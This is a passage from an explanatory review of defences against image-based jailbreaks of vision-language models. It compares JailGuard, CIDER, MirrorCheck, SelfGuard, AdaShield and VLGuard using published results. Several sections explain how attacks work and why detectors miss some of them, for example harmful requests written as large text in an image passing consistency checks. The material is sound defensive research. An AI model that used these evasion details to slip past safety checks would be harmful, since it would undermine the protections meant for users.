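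### Ten ways to alter an image

Zhang and colleagues call each type of alteration a mutator. They wrote ten for images and tested each on its own. Geometric mutators move pixels, the single region mutator changes one part of the image, and photometric mutators change pixel values.

| Mutator | Type | What it does | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | Geometric | Swaps left and right | 79.6% |
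| Vertical flip | Geometric | Swaps top and bottom | 81.0% |
| Rotation | Geometric | Turns the image by up to 180 degrees | 80.2% |
| Crop and resize | Geometric | Cuts out part of the image and rescales it | 77.8% |
| Mask | Region | Covers a small random area in black | 78.8% |
| Solarisation | Photometric | Inverts pixel values above a random level | 77.7% |
| Greyscale | Photometric | Removes the colour | 81.1% |
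| Gaussian blur | Photometric | Softens fine detail | 79.5% |
| Colour jitter | Photometric | Shifts brightness and hue | 76.9% |
| Posterisation | Photometric | Reduces the number of shades per colour | 79.3% |

By default, JailGuard alters each copy by rotation (with a probability of 0.34), blur (0.45) or posterisation (0.21). An optimisation program chose these mutators and probabilities by searching answers the researchers had already collected. None of the three was the best on its own, but they disturb different things. Rotation can make writing hard to read, while blur and posterisation can wipe out small pixel changes.

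The single-mutator results fall in a surprisingly narrow range, from 76.9% to 81.1%. A horizontal flip can produce only two pictures, the original and its mirror image, so most of the eight answers come from repeated queries with the same picture, yet flipping did about as well as blurring. Perhaps one change is enough to break most attacks. Alternatively, the model's answers to attacks may vary between queries even when the picture stays the same, in which case sending eight identical copies might also have worked. Zhang and colleagues' experiment on text inputs does not distinguish between these explanations, because it tried other mutators and detection rules but altered the input every time.

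### The original image test

For the image test, Zhang and colleagues collected 400 attacks that had succeeded against MiniGPT-4, an open VLM from 2023. Half were optimisation-based. The other half were generation-based attacks from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful image-text requests, with the sensitive words written on a blank background or a generated picture. The test included no encoded-image attacks. They added 600 harmless inputs and compared JailGuard with two existing defences: ECSO's harm check, which they applied to the inputs, and Self-reminder, a protective prompt.

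In the table below, precision is the share of flagged inputs that were attacks, and recall is the detection rate. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Attacks flagged (of 400) | Harmless inputs flagged (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, default mix | 82.90% | 74.00% | 88.25% | 353 | 124 |
| JailGuard, greyscale only | 81.10% | 76.18% | 76.75% | 307 | 96 |
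| ECSO | 70.70% | 82.42% | 34.00% | 136 | 29 |
| Self-reminder | 61.50% | 60.87% | 10.50% | 42 | 27 |

JailGuard caught more than twice as many attacks as ECSO, the better of the two baselines, but it also stopped about four times as many harmless inputs. Their accuracy figures are closer because most of the inputs were harmless, and a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 60%. The default mix caught 46 more attacks than greyscale but also raised 28 more false alarms.

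Two features of the test probably inflate JailGuard's results. First, the researchers used 70% of the data to choose the threshold, the mutators and their probabilities, then reported results for the whole set, so most of the test inputs had helped to configure the detector. The single mutators depend less on this tuning, and all of them scored above 76%, so the overall finding does not depend on combining them. Second, the harmless inputs came from the training data of LLaVA and of MiniGPT-4 itself. A model may answer questions it was trained on more consistently than new ones, which would make the harmless inputs easier to tell apart from attacks.

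### More copies catch more attacks and more innocent users

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of copies from 2 to 32, using 200 image inputs. The detection rate of the default mix rose from 60% to 100%. But accuracy peaked at 6 to 14 copies for most mutators and then declined, because harmless inputs also began to produce the occasional odd answer.

Adding copies cannot make up for a small difference in fragility between adversarial and harmless inputs, because it raises the false-alarm rate along with the detection rate. In a simplified model, each altered copy breaks an attack with probability q, independently of the others, and one broken copy is enough to flag the input. The detection rate is then 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ for N copies. With q = 0.3, this is 51% for two copies and 94% for eight. The same formula applies to harmless inputs. If each copy has a 2% chance of producing an odd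 answer, the false-alarm rate is 15% with eight copies and 48% with 32.

An answer can differ from the others without being wrong. When asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, the model usually gave nearly the same sentence, but one reply explained what the Arctic and Antarctic are. Although the replies agreed on the facts, their wording differed enough for the divergence to reach 0.11, above the 0.02 threshold for text.

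### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Most of JailGuard's errors came from its random choice of mutators. The mix misclassified these inputs, although its mutators would have classified them correctly if used individually. JailGuard's accuracy on images would be 98.2% if it always drew a suitable mutator, but it cannot tell in advance which one is suitable.

The remaining errors are harder to fix. Creative requests, such as suggesting names for a group chat, have no single right answer, so the model's replies differ even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues name these requests and harmless questions that sound dangerous as the main causes of false alarms. The attacks that JailGuard missed tended to involve milder harm. The model was unlikely to refuse them in any form, so altering them did not change its answers.

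The researchers also warn that JailGuard's settings are specific to the model and may not work for new types of attack, and they advise developers to retune it for their own system before using it. They exclude models without safety training because an attacker can just ask those for harmful content. A much weaker model would also be unsuitable for answering the altered copies, since its replies may be erratic whatever the input. In a test with 100 attacks, using the stronger GPT-4o to answer the copies improved each mutator's detection by 2% to 13%. Another drawback is that JailGuard needs eight extra queries per input, and using fewer copies makes detection worse.

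### Tests on other models

Later researchers have had much less success with JailGuard on newer VLMs. They mostly report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold, and guessing gives 0.5. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran JailGuard with eight copies against five types of attack. They took harmless inputs from SEED-Bench and MM-Vet v2, which test how well a VLM understands images.

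| VLM | Average AUROC, SEED-Bench | Average AUROC, MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| CogVLM | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The attacks were the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the harmless inputs. SEED-Bench has multiple-choice questions, whereas MM-Vet v2 has open questions that require several skills, and answers to open questions probably vary more. A value below 0.5 means that the harmless inputs tended to produce more divergent answers than the attacks did, the opposite of what the fragility argument predicts. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports a similar result for LLaVA-1.6, an average of 0.55 with harmless inputs from the original MM-Vet. However, JailGuard reached 0.81 on Qwen-VL-Chat, so it does not always fail when the harmless inputs are open questions.

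The original test used only successful attacks, while the attacked inputs used by Liang and colleagues seem to include some that failed. This difference puts JailGuard at a disadvantage here, because a failed attack has no effect on the model for an alteration to remove.

The same problem may explain an even weaker result. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on images meant to hijack web agents, AI systems that browse and act on websites for a user. JailGuard caught 6.8% of the malicious images and flagged 4.5% of the harmless ones. But Liu and colleagues used MiniGPT-4 to describe every image, whichever model the attacker had targeted. Some of the attacks relied on pixel changes computed for a different model, and if MiniGPT-4 never responded to those changes, its descriptions would have been stable. The result is a good reason not to use JailGuard with a stand-in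 model, but weaker evidence against the fragility argument.

### Later methods that alter images

Some newer methods use altered copies to produce a safer answer instead of a verdict. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to nine copies of an image and keeps a tenth unchanged. It embeds the ten answers, sorts them into two clusters and discards the smaller one. The user receives the answer closest to the centre of the larger cluster. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this reduced the success rate of an optimisation-based attack from 41% to 24%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was much harder to attack even without the defence, the rate fell from 3.5% to 1.8%.

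With a majority vote, harmless users always get an answer. But an attack succeeds if it survives in most of the copies, whereas JailGuard needs it to fail in only one. When Zhang and colleagues kept JailGuard's altered copies but decided by majority, using refusal phrases to recognise failed attacks, the detection rate on text attacks dropped from 86% to 42%.

Su and colleagues also tested how much noise an attack can withstand. On part of their benchmark, the success rate fell from 59% without noise to 31% with moderate noise and 26% with three times as much. Adding even more noise did not consistently lower the rate further. The remaining attacks may have been robust to noise, or the model may have been answering some harmful requests that it would have answered without the adversarial image, in which case no amount of noise would make a difference.

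*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends randomised smoothing, originally a defence for image classifiers, to models that generate text. The method adds noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common result, which makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size would alter that result. For these models, the proof covers only changes to the image, because it is unclear what the equivalent of random noise would be for a written prompt. The guarantee is relevant to optimisation-based attacks but not to a request written across the picture.

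*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares embeddings of the image instead of the model's answers. The detector applies a set A of small transformations and measures how far the embedding z of image x moves, using the average cosine similarity

(1/|A|) Σ cos(z(x), z(a(x))), summed over the transformations a in A

It also checks whether transforming the image changes which categories match it best, and how far its match with the top two differs from what is usual for clean images. The second category matters because an attack may strengthen the image's match with the closest alternative to the correct category. Creative requests, whose answers can vary, are not a problem because the detector compares embeddings instead of answers. But this also means that the detector tests for instability in the encoder, and there is no obvious reason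 why a plainly written harmful request would cause any.

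## The case for checking whether image and text agree

Input mutation compares a model's answers with one another, whereas a cross-modal consistency check compares an image with text. Letting a chatbot accept images is what Xu and colleagues call "a double-edged sword", because it gives attackers another input to manipulate but also lets defenders compare the image with the text. An attacker who alters an image to control the model's answer may also change how well the image matches the text. Defenders can measure that match with separate encoders, without retraining the protected model or seeing its weights.

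Checking whether image and text agree only works if attacks change the relation between them, and if that relation stays steady enough for harmless inputs that a threshold can separate them from attacks. CIDER compares the image with the user's request, while another detector, MirrorCheck, compares it with the model's own description of the image.

### Why a jailbreak image resembles the request

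In an optimisation-based jailbreak, the attacker searches for an image x that maximises log p(a | q, x), where q is a harmful request and a is the desired answer. Xu and colleagues reason that this search puts some of the request's meaning into the image. The altered image's embedding should then lie closer to the request's than an ordinary photograph's would, even if a person sees nothing unusual in the image.

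They tested this with 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They paired each request with five adversarial images from an existing attack and five ordinary photographs, which made 200 adversarial and 200 clean pairs. They used the encoders of LLaVA-1.5-7B to measure the cosine similarity between the image and text in each pair. For any given request, the adversarial images were almost always closer to the text than the photographs were.

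The same five images accompanied all 40 requests, so the closeness probably doesn't come from the content of any single request. More likely, the images encode something that harmful requests have in common. If so, a defender could expect the same signal whatever the attacker asks for. However, the finding rests on five images from one attack.

The similarity between an image and a request depends partly on the request's wording and subject. Some requests are fairly close to any photograph and others are far from nearly every image, so a detector cannot refuse every image that is close to the text. Xu and colleagues found that the similarities of clean and adversarial pairs overlapped too much for a fixed cut-off to separate them.

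They solved this by comparing each image with a cleaned version of itself. They ran the images through a diffusion-based denoiser, a model that removes noise in many small steps, and measured the similarity again as it worked. The adversarial images' similarity to the harmful requests fell steadily, while the similarity of the clean images changed much less. The size of the fall separated the two groups far better than the original similarity did.

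### CIDER's rule

CIDER embeds the text and the original image, then denoises the image for up to 350 steps and embeds it again every 50 steps. It refuses the request if, at any of these points k,

cos(E_text, E_image) − cos(E_text, E_denoised,k) > τ

where E stands for an embedding and τ is the threshold, which Xu and colleagues set so that 95% of clean images pass. If no fall exceeds τ, the protected model receives the original image and text.

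The invented similarity values below show why the fall in similarity is more useful than the starting value. Two harmful requests, A and B, are each paired once with an ordinary photograph and once with an adversarial image. The threshold is 0.02.

| Input | Similarity before denoising | Lowest similarity during denoising | Largest fall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A, photograph | 0.180 | 0.175 | 0.005 | Passes |
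| Request A, adversarial image | 0.220 | 0.185 | 0.035 | Refused |
| Request B, photograph | 0.250 | 0.242 | 0.008 | Passes |
| Request B, adversarial image | 0.290 | 0.250 | 0.040 | Refused |

A fixed similarity cut-off low enough to catch the adversarial image with request A (0.220) would also flag the photograph with request B (0.250). The falls in similarity do not overlap, because subtracting one similarity from another removes most of the request's effect.

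CIDER lets both photographs through even though the accompanying requests are harmful. It checks only whether someone has tampered with the image, and leaves it to the protected model to refuse harmful requests.

### CIDER's original results

For the main test, Xu and colleagues made 800 pairs from 160 HarmBench requests and images from the same attack. They then tested requests from another collection, RedTeam-2k, and a different optimisation-based attack, ImgJP. The table gives the detection rate and the attack success rates without and with CIDER.

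| Test | Detection rate | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests | 79.69% | about 60% → 0% | about 57% → 9% |
| RedTeam-2k requests | 81.37% | 30% → 2% | 44% → 16% |
| ImgJP attack | 93.87% | 61% → 3.5% | 52.5% → 4% |

The ImgJP result matters most, because Xu and colleagues had developed CIDER on images from the other attack. Unlike CIDER's, JailGuard's detection rate depends on the model it protects. On the HarmBench requests, it ranged from 32% with InstructBLIP to 94% with GPT-4V, the only model with which JailGuard did better than CIDER.

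CIDER missed a fifth of the HarmBench pairs, but none of the missed pairs drew a harmful answer from LLaVA. The published rates for RedTeam-2k imply that CIDER missed 149 of 800 pairs, and that MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 125 of these, compared with about 15 for LLaVA. MiniGPT-4 might have answered many of those requests whatever image came with them, and detecting altered images would not prevent that.

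When Xu and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a traditional smoothing filter, the average attack success rate across four open models rose only modestly, from 3.2% to 5.1%, mostly because of LLaVA. Refusing the input mattered much more than the choice of denoiser. Passing on the denoised image instead protected far less, because a partial fall in similarity is enough to identify an attack but often not enough to stop it.

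CIDER did much less well in a later test on other models, reported in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The test included VAJM, the attack on which Xu and colleagues had developed CIDER. CIDER's AUROC was 0.72 on Qwen2.5-VL but worse than guessing on CogVLM (0.43) and LLaVA (0.30), where similarity tended to fall more for harmless inputs than for attacks.

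This may be because Xu and colleagues developed CIDER on clean photographs paired with unrelated harmful requests, which left little similarity for denoising to remove. Real users mostly ask about what is in the picture, so their questions do resemble it, and a denoiser that blurs the relevant details could cause the drop in similarity that CIDER flags. In Xu and colleagues' own test of ordinary tasks, adding CIDER lowered the models' scores by about 30%, which is consistent with this explanation.

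### Redrawing the picture from its description

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, deal mainly with integrity attacks, which make the model misreport the picture. Because the user's question is innocent, the text offers nothing for the image to be suspiciously close to. MirrorCheck instead tests whether the model's description fits the picture, in three steps:

1. The protected model F describes the image x, giving a text t = F(x).
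2. An image generator G, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a new picture from that text, x′ = G(t).
3. An image encoder E embeds both pictures, and MirrorCheck flags the input if cos(E(x), E(x′)) is below a threshold.

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog on a beach so that the model describes a red bus in a street. The generator then draws a bus, and the similarity between the embeddings of the drawing and the photograph is low. If the photograph is unaltered, the model describes a dog on a beach and the generator draws that. The dog may be a different breed and face the other way, but the embeddings should still be fairly close because they represent what a picture contains more than its exact pixels.

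Comparing the image directly with the description would be simpler and need no generator. Fares and colleagues avoid this because models that match images with text often ignore word order and struggle to tell who is doing what to whom. Their experiments support the choice. The table shows how accurately several methods separated clean images from attacked ones. There were equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50%.

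| Model and task | Direct comparison | JailGuard | CIDER | MirrorCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser, captioning | 59% | 81% | 84% | 96% |
| BLIP-2, description | 58% | 89% | 87% | 98% |
| LLaVA, answering questions | 52% | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| OpenFlamingo, answering questions | 51% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| MiniGPT-4, answering questions | 51% | 85% | 85% | 66% |

Generating a new picture from the model's text made a weak signal much stronger in every row, but MirrorCheck was the best of these methods only when the model was asked to describe the image. An answer to a question may mention only one object or detail, which gives the generator little to draw from. A service could also ask the model for a full caption. This would take another query, and an attack that falsifies one answer might leave the caption correct.

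The comparison also fails if the attack has fooled the encoder used to make it. For UniDiffuser, one encoder gave clean images an average similarity of 0.72 to their redrawn versions and attacked images 0.41. Another gave clean images 0.75 and attacked ones 0.81, so detection with it was right only 37% of the time. The attacker had probably computed the pixel changes on that second encoder, which would then register the false content in both the original and the redrawn picture. Fares and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over several encoders. They also built a version that picks its generator and encoders at random, to make the check harder to evade for an attacker who knows how it works.

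Fares and colleagues chose the threshold with the largest gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate. This requires examples of the attack, whereas CIDER's threshold requires only clean images. One version of Fares and colleagues' method, which averaged five encoders, detected 87% of attacks on UniDiffuser but also flagged 13% of clean images. The full process took about 15 seconds per image.

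### Why a visible request can pass both checks

CIDER flags an image that is too close to the user's request, while MirrorCheck flags one that is too far from the model's description of it, so the two rules are compatible. A jailbreak image can be unusually close to a harmful request while the model still describes the visible scene correctly. MirrorCheck would miss that image, and would catch a jailbreak only if the pixel changes also made the description wrong. Whether they do seems to vary between models. In the test by Liang and colleagues, MirrorCheck's AUROC on the VAJM jailbreak was 0.91 for LLaVA but only 0.35 for Qwen2.5-VL.

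A generation-based attack need not produce either signal. Suppose the picture shows a harmful request in large printed letters, and the accompanying text only asks the model to respond to what is written there. The letters remain legible after denoising, so the similarity between image and text need not fall. When MirrorCheck is applied, the model can accurately describe the picture as a page of writing, and the generator then draws one. The model has read the request correctly but failed to refuse it.

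Xu and colleagues designed CIDER for optimisation-based jailbreaks and describe its effect on other attacks as uncertain. It can still detect some visible requests. On Qwen2.5-VL, its AUROC was 0.94 against FC-Attack, which presents the request as a flowchart. Perhaps the denoiser damaged the small lettering and so reduced the similarity between image and text. If so, the detection was a side effect of the layout, which an attacker could change by using larger letters.

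Transcribing the image is a more direct way to catch such requests. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a VLM transcribe images that contained harmful requests and passed the transcripts to text-only safety filters. The transcripts raised the share of harmful requests blocked from zero to between 67% and 90%, but some filters also blocked many more harmless inputs. This kind of defence gives an existing filter the words in the image but does not test whether image and text agree.

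### Learning what normal pairs look like

CIDER and MirrorCheck each rely on one hand-chosen measure of agreement. The newer *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) learns the difference between matching and mismatched pairs from examples, which might allow it to recognise visible requests too. It creates mismatched pairs from harmless image-text pairs by attaching a question from another pair, replacing important words in the question, or covering the part of the picture that the question is about. A small classifier learns from the CLIP features of the image and text to tell the altered pairs from the originals. Its training data contains no real attacks.

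This mismatch score alone reached an AUROC of 0.87 on MM-SafetyBench, 0.92 on JailBreakV-28K and 0.91 on FigStep, all of which include requests placed visibly in images. SelfGuard adds a second score that measures how strongly the input matches a stored list of harmful concepts, and a third that is sensitive to wording and layouts that disguise a request. With all three scores, the AUROC was about 0.98 on each collection.

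These results suggest that visible requests differ from normal inputs, even if denoising or redrawing does not reveal the difference. A FigStep image contains only writing, and the text beside it contains almost no information about the subject. This combination is unusual but not necessarily harmful. The harmless inputs all came from MM-Vet, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell one data set from another.

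Jing and colleagues examined this risk by rewriting the MM-Vet questions to make them longer, more complex or more like templates. SelfGuard then caught 99% of the attacks but flagged 20% of the harmless inputs, which was still the lowest false-alarm rate of the methods they compared. The rewriting changed only the questions, not the images. MM-Vet contains some pictures with text, but a harder test would use many harmless screenshots, forms and posters, which look much more like FigStep images than photographs do.

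On the more recent Qwen3-VL-8B, SelfGuard also offered little advantage over a simpler defence. Undefended, the model refused 53% of the harmful MM-SafetyBench inputs. Adding SelfGuard raised the share stopped to 99.5% and blocked no harmless inputs. A fixed protective prompt from AdaShield also stopped 99.5%, with very few false alarms. On the older LLaVA-1.5, the same prompt stopped just as many attacks but caused considerably more false alarms, so a separate detector was more useful there.

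### Comparing one image with many texts

Detectors for attacks that alter pixels can also work without the user's text or the model's description. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* compares each image with a fixed bank of general phrases. An attack can keep the image's similarity to any one phrase plausible, but keeping the whole pattern of similarities normal is harder. The detector also uses small transformations, much like input mutation.

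The phrases fall into seven broad categories. The detector records how strongly the image matches each category and whether phrases with related meanings receive similar scores. If sᵢ is the image's similarity to phrase i, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between phrases i and j, the irregularity of the pattern is

E = ½ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

E is low when linked phrases match the image to similar degrees. As a hypothetical example, a picture of a ship should match "boat" and "harbour" about equally well, so an image that matches one strongly and the other hardly at all raises E. A small classifier combines these measurements with others, including the effects of blurring or shifting the image slightly.

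The classifier's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.9995 on the type of attack it had trained on. After training on one standard attack, it reached 0.90 to 0.998 on four others. The category measurements alone gave an AUROC of 0.947 in one test and detected 74% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, so much of the signal comes from the comparison with text. However, these attacks made CLIP-type models misclassify images, and the results do not show whether jailbreak images disturb the pattern in the same way.

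*VALD*, a defence against false descriptions by Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), compares embeddings of the image and ten altered copies instead of comparing the image with text. If the embeddings agree, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, the model describes every copy, and the system compares the descriptions using JailGuard's divergence measure. If they differ too much, a separate language model combines them, keeping details that recur and dropping those that appear only once or twice. About 95% of clean images pass the first check because Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold to allow 5% false alarms. A false alarm does less harm than under CIDER, because the user still receives a description instead of a refusal.

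## Which attacks does each defence stop?

Researchers usually test a new defence on attacks, models and requests of their own choosing, so comparing the published results for JailGuard, CIDER and VLGuard gives little evidence of which works best. Benchmarks that run several defences against the same attacks allow a fairer comparison. MMJ-Bench tests one defence of each main type: VLGuard (safety fine-tuning), JailGuard (input mutation) and CIDER (cross-modal consistency checks). It also tests a protective prompt called AdaShield.

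### The attacks in MMJ-Bench

Weng and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and used six attack methods to turn them into image-text inputs. They ran one method, VisualAdv, in three versions that differ in how much the attacker may change the pixels. They tested the attacks on six open models: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 7B and MiniGPT-4 13B. Two judges, GPT-4 and HarmBench's own classifier, decided whether each answer was harmful. The last two columns show average attack success across the six models with no added defence.

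| Attack | Family | What the image contains | GPT-4 judge | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Generation | The request in written words | 51.7% | 25.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Generation | A related generated picture with key words written on it | 39.1% | 22.2% |
| Hades | Generation | Written words, a harmful generated picture and computed pixel changes | 54.1% | 26.4% |
| VisualAdv, small changes | Optimisation | Pixel changes meant to work with any request | 41.5% | 36.5% |
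| VisualAdv, larger changes | Optimisation | The same, with more freedom to alter the image | 39.5% | 36.6% |
| VisualAdv, no limit | Optimisation | A computed pattern that need not resemble a photograph | 44.1% | 39.8% |
| ImgJP | Optimisation | A pattern computed on several models at once | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| AttackVLM | Optimisation | Pixel changes estimated from the target's answers | 42.3% | 38.1% |

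The scores from the two judges, GPT-4 and the classifier, differ by at most five percentage points on the optimisation-based attacks, but by 17 to 28 points on the generation-based ones. As a result, Hades is the most successful attack by GPT-4's scores, while ImgJP is the most successful by the classifier's. Weng and colleagues report only the classifier's scores for the defences. GPT-4 would probably have found more harmful answers to the generation-based attacks that got past the defences.

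Hades combines visible content with computed pixel changes, so it does not fit neatly into one family. A defence might weaken it by countering either component. MMJ-Bench has no encoded-image attacks.

### How AdaShield's protective prompt works

AdaShield leaves the image unchanged. If P is its safety instruction and Q is the user's text, the model receives

Q̂ = P ⊕ Q

where ⊕ means joining the two texts. According to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of safety in longer conversations, P tells the model to check both image and text for unsafe intent, to refuse if it finds any and otherwise to answer normally.

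AdaShield has two versions. AdaShield-S uses one handwritten instruction for every input. In AdaShield-A, a second language model repeatedly rewrites that instruction using a small set of malicious examples (*Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety*, 2025). This produces a pool of instructions for different kinds of attack, from which the system picks the most suitable one for each input.

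AdaShield-A can also leave the instruction out when an input is not similar enough to anything in the pool. This keeps the model from being overcautious with harmless inputs, but it makes the defence depend partly on recognising attacks. An unfamiliar attack might also fall below the similarity threshold and reach the model without the instruction.

### What the four defences achieved

The table shows the average success rate that remained after each defence. The VLGuard figures cover four models and the others cover six.

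| Attack | No defence | VLGuard | AdaShield-A | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 25.1% | 8.5% | 0.9% | Not tested | 12.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 22.2% | 7.5% | 2.0% | Not tested | 11.7% |
| Hades | 26.4% | 2.9% | 2.8% | Not tested | 16.3% |
| VisualAdv, small changes | 36.5% | 2.6% | Not tested | 4.3% | 24.1% |
| VisualAdv, larger changes | 36.6% | 3.6% | Not tested | 12.0% | 26.5% |
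| VisualAdv, no limit | 39.8% | 2.6% | Not tested | 2.8% | 25.9% |
| ImgJP | 42.1% | 2.3% | Not tested | 2.7% | 20.8% |
| AttackVLM | 38.1% | 0.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 19.6% |

Weng and colleagues rank the defences by how many percentage points each lowers the average attack success rate. VLGuard ranks first or second on every attack, and JailGuard is the weakest overall. CIDER ranks first on three of the four optimisation-based attacks it was tested against, even though the table shows slightly lower success rates with VLGuard.

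This is because the two averages cover different models. Weng and colleagues did not fine-tune InstructBLIP, which had no official training scripts, or the larger MiniGPT-4. The optimisation-based attacks were unusually successful on both models, so CIDER had more successful attacks to stop. On the four models that both defences protected, all four attacks succeeded less often against VLGuard than against CIDER. The gap was about one percentage point or less for three of the attacks, but VisualAdv with larger changes succeeded 3.6% of the time against VLGuard and 9.1% against CIDER.

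CIDER's results are also not fully independent. Yue Xu and Wenjie Wang worked on both MMJ-Bench and CIDER, and they had developed CIDER using VisualAdv images. The published rates also suggest that CIDER was tested on 160 of the 200 requests and AdaShield-A on 175, because only those totals give whole numbers of successes. The remaining requests may have been used to set CIDER's threshold and refine AdaShield's instructions. If so, both defences had already been adjusted using similar requests.

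AdaShield-A was the best defence against FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. AdaShield-S, which uses a fixed instruction, did almost as well, letting through 3.1% of FigStep attacks and 3.5% of MM-SafetyBench attacks, but it let through 7.2% of Hades attacks. On Qwen-VL, Weng and colleagues found that the fixed instruction raised Hades's success rate from 11% to 16%. With AdaShield-A, the adaptive version, the rate was 0.6%.

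### VLGuard's failure on Qwen-VL

VLGuard worked much better on LLaVA than on Qwen-VL, a difference its averages don't show. It reduced the success rate of all eight attacks to zero on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. On Qwen-VL, it reduced FigStep's success rate only from 42% to 33% and MM-SafetyBench's from 27% to 25%.

Qwen-VL accounts for nearly all of VLGuard's average failure rate on FigStep. With Qwen-VL excluded, VLGuard and AdaShield-A perform about equally well against all three generation-based attacks. The fine-tuning may have taught Qwen-VL to refuse only inputs that resembled the training examples, but MMJ-Bench does not test this explanation.

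JailGuard was the weakest defence on average, but on Qwen-VL it did better than VLGuard against seven of the eight attacks, so the averages alone are a poor basis for choosing a defence for that model. JailGuard reduced FigStep's success rate to 9%, perhaps because rotating the images made the text in them hard to read.

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, reach a similar conclusion about written attacks. They varied text size and visual conditions, found that patterns of weakness differed greatly across VLMs, and therefore rule out a single defence for all of them.

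MiniGPT-4's low attack success rates on FigStep partly reflect its failure to understand the attack, which Weng and colleagues found it mistook for a request to draw a picture. Without any defence, FigStep succeeded only 6% of the time on the smaller MiniGPT-4, so the 1% that remained after VLGuard is much less impressive than the 0% rates on LLaVA. A version of MiniGPT-4 that read images better might have been more able to comply, and so have needed the defence more.

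### How much the computed pixel changes mattered

VLGuard's zeros against the optimisation-based attacks are doubtful evidence that safety fine-tuning can stop computed pixel changes, because a blank image was about as effective as those attacks. When Weng and colleagues sent the harmful requests with a blank image, the models gave harmful answers 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.5% to 42.1% for the optimisation-based attacks and 22.6% for text alone.

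On LLaVA-1.5, the blank image succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 58.5% for VisualAdv with small changes and 57% for ImgJP, so the pixel changes appear to have contributed almost nothing on that model. LLaVA-1.5 answered many plainly worded harmful requests as long as some image came with them. VLGuard trained it to refuse those requests, which is useful, but this is little evidence that it could withstand pixel changes that do affect its behaviour.

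The distinction helps explain why ImgJP succeeded 88% of the time in Yin and colleagues' test of a VLGuard-trained LLaVA of the same size. Their attacker computed the pixel changes on the fine-tuned model itself, while the ImgJP images in MMJ-Bench came from other models with no added defence. None of the attacks in MMJ-Bench was adapted to the defences.

*MMJailBench* (2026) identifies a broader version of this problem. Existing benchmarks often change the wording of the request, the content of the picture and where the instruction appears all at once, so it is unclear which change caused a high success rate. The paper introduces a benchmark that varies these factors separately. The blank-image comparison does something similar on a small scale.

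### Why JailGuard depends on the model it protects

If a model answers a harmful request however the image is rotated, its answers agree and JailGuard passes the attack as an ordinary input. If the model refuses every rotated copy, JailGuard flags the attack, but the model would probably have refused the original as well. JailGuard's detection rate can therefore be highest on models that would refuse most attacks without it.

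Xu and colleagues found that JailGuard detected 32% of VisualAdv attacks with InstructBLIP, 40% with LLaVA-1.5, 70% with MiniGPT-4, 78% with Qwen-VL and 94% with GPT-4V. They attribute the differences to how well developers had trained each model to refuse.

Xu and colleagues also report that attacks succeeded slightly more often with JailGuard than without it on GPT-4V, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. JailGuard can only replace an answer with a refusal, so it should not increase the number of harmful answers. The small increases are probably random variation between runs.

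MMJ-Bench results show which attacks JailGuard caught. The table below covers VisualAdv with small changes. The last column gives the success rate that would remain if JailGuard had flagged successful and failed attacks at the same rate.

| Model | Blank image succeeds | Attack succeeds, no defence | Inputs flagged | Attack succeeds with JailGuard | Expected if flags fell evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
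| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 47.0% | 34.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 31.5% | 33.5% | 64.0% | 25.0% | 12.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 4.5% | 13.0% | 76.5% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 10.5% | 38.0% | 24.0% | 16.0% | 28.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 60.5% | 27.5% | 69.5% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 73.5% | 48.5% | 48.0% | 36.0% | 25.2% |

On LLaVA-1.5, 117 of the 200 attacks worked without a defence. JailGuard flagged 82 inputs, but 94 attacks still worked. If the model's answers were otherwise the same, JailGuard flagged 23 of the 117 attacks that would have worked (about 20%) and 59 of the 83 that would have failed anyway (71%).

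InstructBLIP shows the opposite pattern. It had the lowest detection rate in the table, with JailGuard flagging only 48 inputs, but successful attacks fell by 44, from 76 to 32. Nearly every flag therefore stopped an attack that would have succeeded.

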